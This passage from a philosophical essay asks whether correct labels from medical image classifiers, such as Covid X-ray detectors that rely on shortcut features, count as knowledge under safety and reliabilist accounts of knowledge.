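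DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to redraw chest X-rays to look like they belonged to the opposite class. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the redrawn X-rays typically fooled the hundreds of models the team audited. But the network had changed the lungs as well as the letters and borders. A classifier that used only the lungs might also have changed its label, so this result alone does not show reliance on shortcuts.

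Other work suggests that the problem is widespread. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports similar observations from comparing 655 films of Covid patients with 1,069 pre-pandemic films of pneumonia. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not limited to Covid and that more data does not necessarily help. Better data may help, since *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast separated the classes in COVIDx, an open collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

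Suppose a detector labels an X-ray as Covid because of the style of a letter on it, and the patient does have Covid. The label is correct for a reason unrelated to the disease. It is unsafe if a healthy patient's X-ray could easily have had a letter in the same style. But if a hospital uses that style only on its Covid ward and is unlikely to change this, the label could be safe there. So whether luck in the process makes a label unsafe also depends on the environment.

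### A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid

Vandenburgh illustrates luck in the environment with an imagined detector that reliably distinguishes Covid patients from healthy people but also labels SARS patients as having Covid. The table shows two hospitals, each with 100 patients whom the detector labels as having Covid with a confidence of 0.95.

| | Covid patients | SARS patients | Correct labels |
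|---|---|---|---|
| SARS is rare | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| SARS is common | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The detector is calibrated only at the first hospital, a familiar effect of the different mix of patients at the second. Vandenburgh further claims that a doctor who relies on one of the 50 correct labels at the second hospital is right but does not know that the patient has Covid, like Henry among the barn facades. Even if the detector based the label on real signs of Covid in the lungs, the patient could easily have been a SARS patient with the same label.

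Vandenburgh suggests deciding which possibilities are near by treating the patient as a random draw from the local population. A possibility is then near if its probability, given the detector's output, exceeds some threshold, which Vandenburgh's argument leaves unspecified. If the threshold is 10%, SARS is a near possibility only at the second hospital. Lowering it to 1% makes SARS near at both hospitals, so no Covid label from this detector is safe at either.

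### Whether a calibrated 0.95 can be knowledge

In a well-known thought experiment, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming the company would be right in 80% of such cases, but this evidence seems too weak to hold the company liable. Its share of the buses would be the same whichever bus had caused the crash, so a belief based on that share could easily have been false.

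Vandenburgh argues that some classifiers provide evidence of this kind. One example is a rare-disease classifier that, like the program that calls every film healthy, is usually right only because few patients are ill. Training also rewards accuracy whether or not it comes from the right features. In a subtler case, a network might judge that a patient is elderly and infer Covid because the disease is more common in older people. DeGrave, who described this shortcut to the Allen School, called it "not wrong per se". Such a network could be calibrated, but its evidence would be about the patient's age group and not her lungs.

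The analogy is weaker for a classifier that responds to the disease itself. If the patient had been healthy, her film would probably have looked different, and so would the output. Such a classifier is more like an eyewitness who is occasionally wrong.

When such a classifier gives a label with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, whether the label can be knowledge depends on where the classifier's errors are. Suppose that 90 of every 100 films with this confidence show an unmistakable sign of Covid, and the classifier is always right about them. The other ten are ambiguous, and it is right about half of them. A label on one of the 90 clear films may be safe, but 0.95 is too low for that film. Suppose instead that all 100 films show the same shadow, which has a cause other than Covid in five of them. Then 0.95 is right for every film, but each patient could have been one of the five, so no label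 is safe under the strong version. The case for calling a label knowledge therefore gets weaker as 0.95 becomes more accurate for each individual film.

The doctor may still know that the patient's chance of having Covid is about 95%. This belief remains true in nearby worlds where the patient has a different illness, provided that the shadow is just as strong a sign of Covid there. At the hospital where SARS is common, the corresponding belief about the SARS-blind detector is false. So when a classifier gives probabilities, it makes sense to ask whether both the label and the probability are known.

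### An irrelevant feature that causes no errors

Relying on an irrelevant feature does not always make a label unsafe. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that has to identify whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives y, an irrelevant feature that is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5.

| x | y | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
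| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

When x and y are both 1, an explanation method could reasonably attribute part of the score to y. But y never moves the score across the threshold, so every answer is right and would still have been right if y had taken its other value. So a saliency map that highlights an irrelevant feature is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the label is unsafe.

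The confidence can change even when the label stays the same. Suppose the program uses the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−4(z − 0.5))) to turn z into a probability that x is 1. When x is 1, the probability is 0.88 if y is 0 and 0.96 if y is 1, although the answer is equally certain in both cases. Editing the Covid films had a similar but much larger effect.

### Accurate predictions that do not predict

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, reach a related conclusion about programs that learn to predict signals from their sensors. A program that outputs random numbers may be exactly right at one moment, so one correct prediction is not enough for knowledge. Measuring accuracy over more situations raises the reference class problem again, and they argue that nothing in the world makes one set of situations the right one to use.

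Kearney and Pilarski's main example uses recordings of a person controlling a robotic arm. Two programs estimated a weighted sum of the elbow's angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds, with sooner moments counting more. They used the same learning method but represented the sensor data differently. One program's output rose and fell before the angle did. The other's only followed the current angle, yet it had the lower error throughout the trial. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that judging by accuracy alone would favour the program that was not really predicting.

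The example shows a mismatch between the error measure and the purpose more clearly than it shows luck. If the angle usually changes slowly, following it will reliably give a low average error. But a prediction is most useful to a controller when the arm is about to move. A reliabilist could accept the example and measure errors at those moments instead.

### Which possibilities are near

The safety condition is only as precise as the idea of a nearby world, and distance between inputs is a poor substitute for distance between worlds. Vandenburgh points out that a patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to one side. The world where that happened is very close to the actual one, but nearly every pixel of the film could be different. Conversely, a hacker could replace a healthy patient's film with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The distance between the copy and the original is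 zero, but the world where this happens is far from the actual one. Methods that compare a film with its nearest training examples therefore do not directly measure safety.

Goldman raised a similar difficulty by asking whether facades matter if they exist only in Sweden and not in Henry's district. He did not settle whether any set of relevant alternatives is correct, but he leaned toward the view that the meaning of "know" does not determine one. On that view, two people could disagree about whether a doctor knows a diagnosis because they have different alternatives in mind.

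Some philosophers also dispute the verdict that Henry lacks knowledge, because he sees a real barn and his good eyesight explains why he is right. If that is enough for knowledge, a doctor could know from the detector's correct label that a patient has Covid, even where SARS is common. The doctor would still have a practical reason not to rely on the detector there, because half of its Covid labels are wrong.

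Both versions of safety have awkward consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which all the facades are red, but some of the real barns are blue. Mary sees a blue barn. Her belief that it is a blue barn is strongly safe, because there are no blue facades. Her belief that it is a barn is not strongly safe, because she could easily have seen a red facade and believed that it was a barn. If knowledge requires strong safety, she can know that it is a blue barn without knowing that it is a barn. Weak safety avoids this only by allowing some errors in nearby worlds. It then implies that people can know before the draw that their lottery ticket will lose, which many epistemologists deny.

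Statistical practice fits neither version well. The procedure behind a standard 95% confidence interval misses the true value one time in twenty. A researcher could easily have drawn a misleading sample, so under the strong version, many correct statistical conclusions would not count as knowledge. Under the weak version, each of 100 independent diagnoses with a 99% chance of being right might count as known, but the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. A doctor could know every diagnosis on a list without knowing that the list contains no errors. Statisticians avoid the problem by reporting error rates instead of dividing conclusions into known and unknown.

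Safety is also not enough for knowledge. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta argue that a belief can be safe and still lucky if its content could not easily have been false. For example, a program that ignores every film and reports "no smallpox" would be right in all nearby worlds because smallpox has been eradicated, but its report would not be based on any evidence about the patient.

A reliabilist may object that only accuracy in actual use matters. On this view, which Vandenburgh discusses, reliance on odd features is a problem only if it leads to errors. If a detector is right 95% of the time at a hospital and stays that way, patients there gain little from one that gives the same labels for better reasons. But it is hard to know that the detector will stay accurate. One that relies on the style of a letter may fail when the hospital changes its equipment, and this failure cannot be predicted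 from its past accuracy. Dunn's version of reliabilism can explain the concern without the safety condition, because it already counts nearby cases that did not happen. It is still disputed whether a high success rate in those cases is enough.

### What tests on altered inputs can show

Developers can test part of the safety condition by changing one feature of an input and keeping the rest. If a network correctly identifies a gull over water, they can replace the gull with a warbler, a land bird. If the network still outputs "gull", Vandenburgh counts the original identification as unsafe. This assumes that a warbler over water is a near possibility, and Vandenburgh acknowledges that birds and their backgrounds are not independent. The corresponding test for Covid combines healthy lungs with the letter from a Covid film. This test is most directly relevant to safety if the label changes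 and the hospital could easily have produced such a film.

These tests cover only the features that someone thinks to change, and they do not measure how common a dangerous alternative is. Films of SARS patients can show that the detector confuses SARS with Covid, but the hospital needs diagnoses to find out how many of its patients have SARS. If Covid and another illness can produce identical films, editing the films cannot expose the error.

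Testing a Covid detector at another hospital does not always reveal that its correct answers are right by luck. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays passed through the body, on films from new hospitals too. If either is correlated with Covid at both hospitals, a detector that relies on it will pass the external test.

Researchers have changed a network's label by altering a single pixel, but Vandenburgh argues that a label can still be safe if nobody is likely to tamper with the films. Similarly, people can know they are looking at a zebra even though someone could have painted a mule to look like one. If tampering became common, a correct label on an untouched film could be unsafe, because a doctor could easily have received the same label for an altered one.
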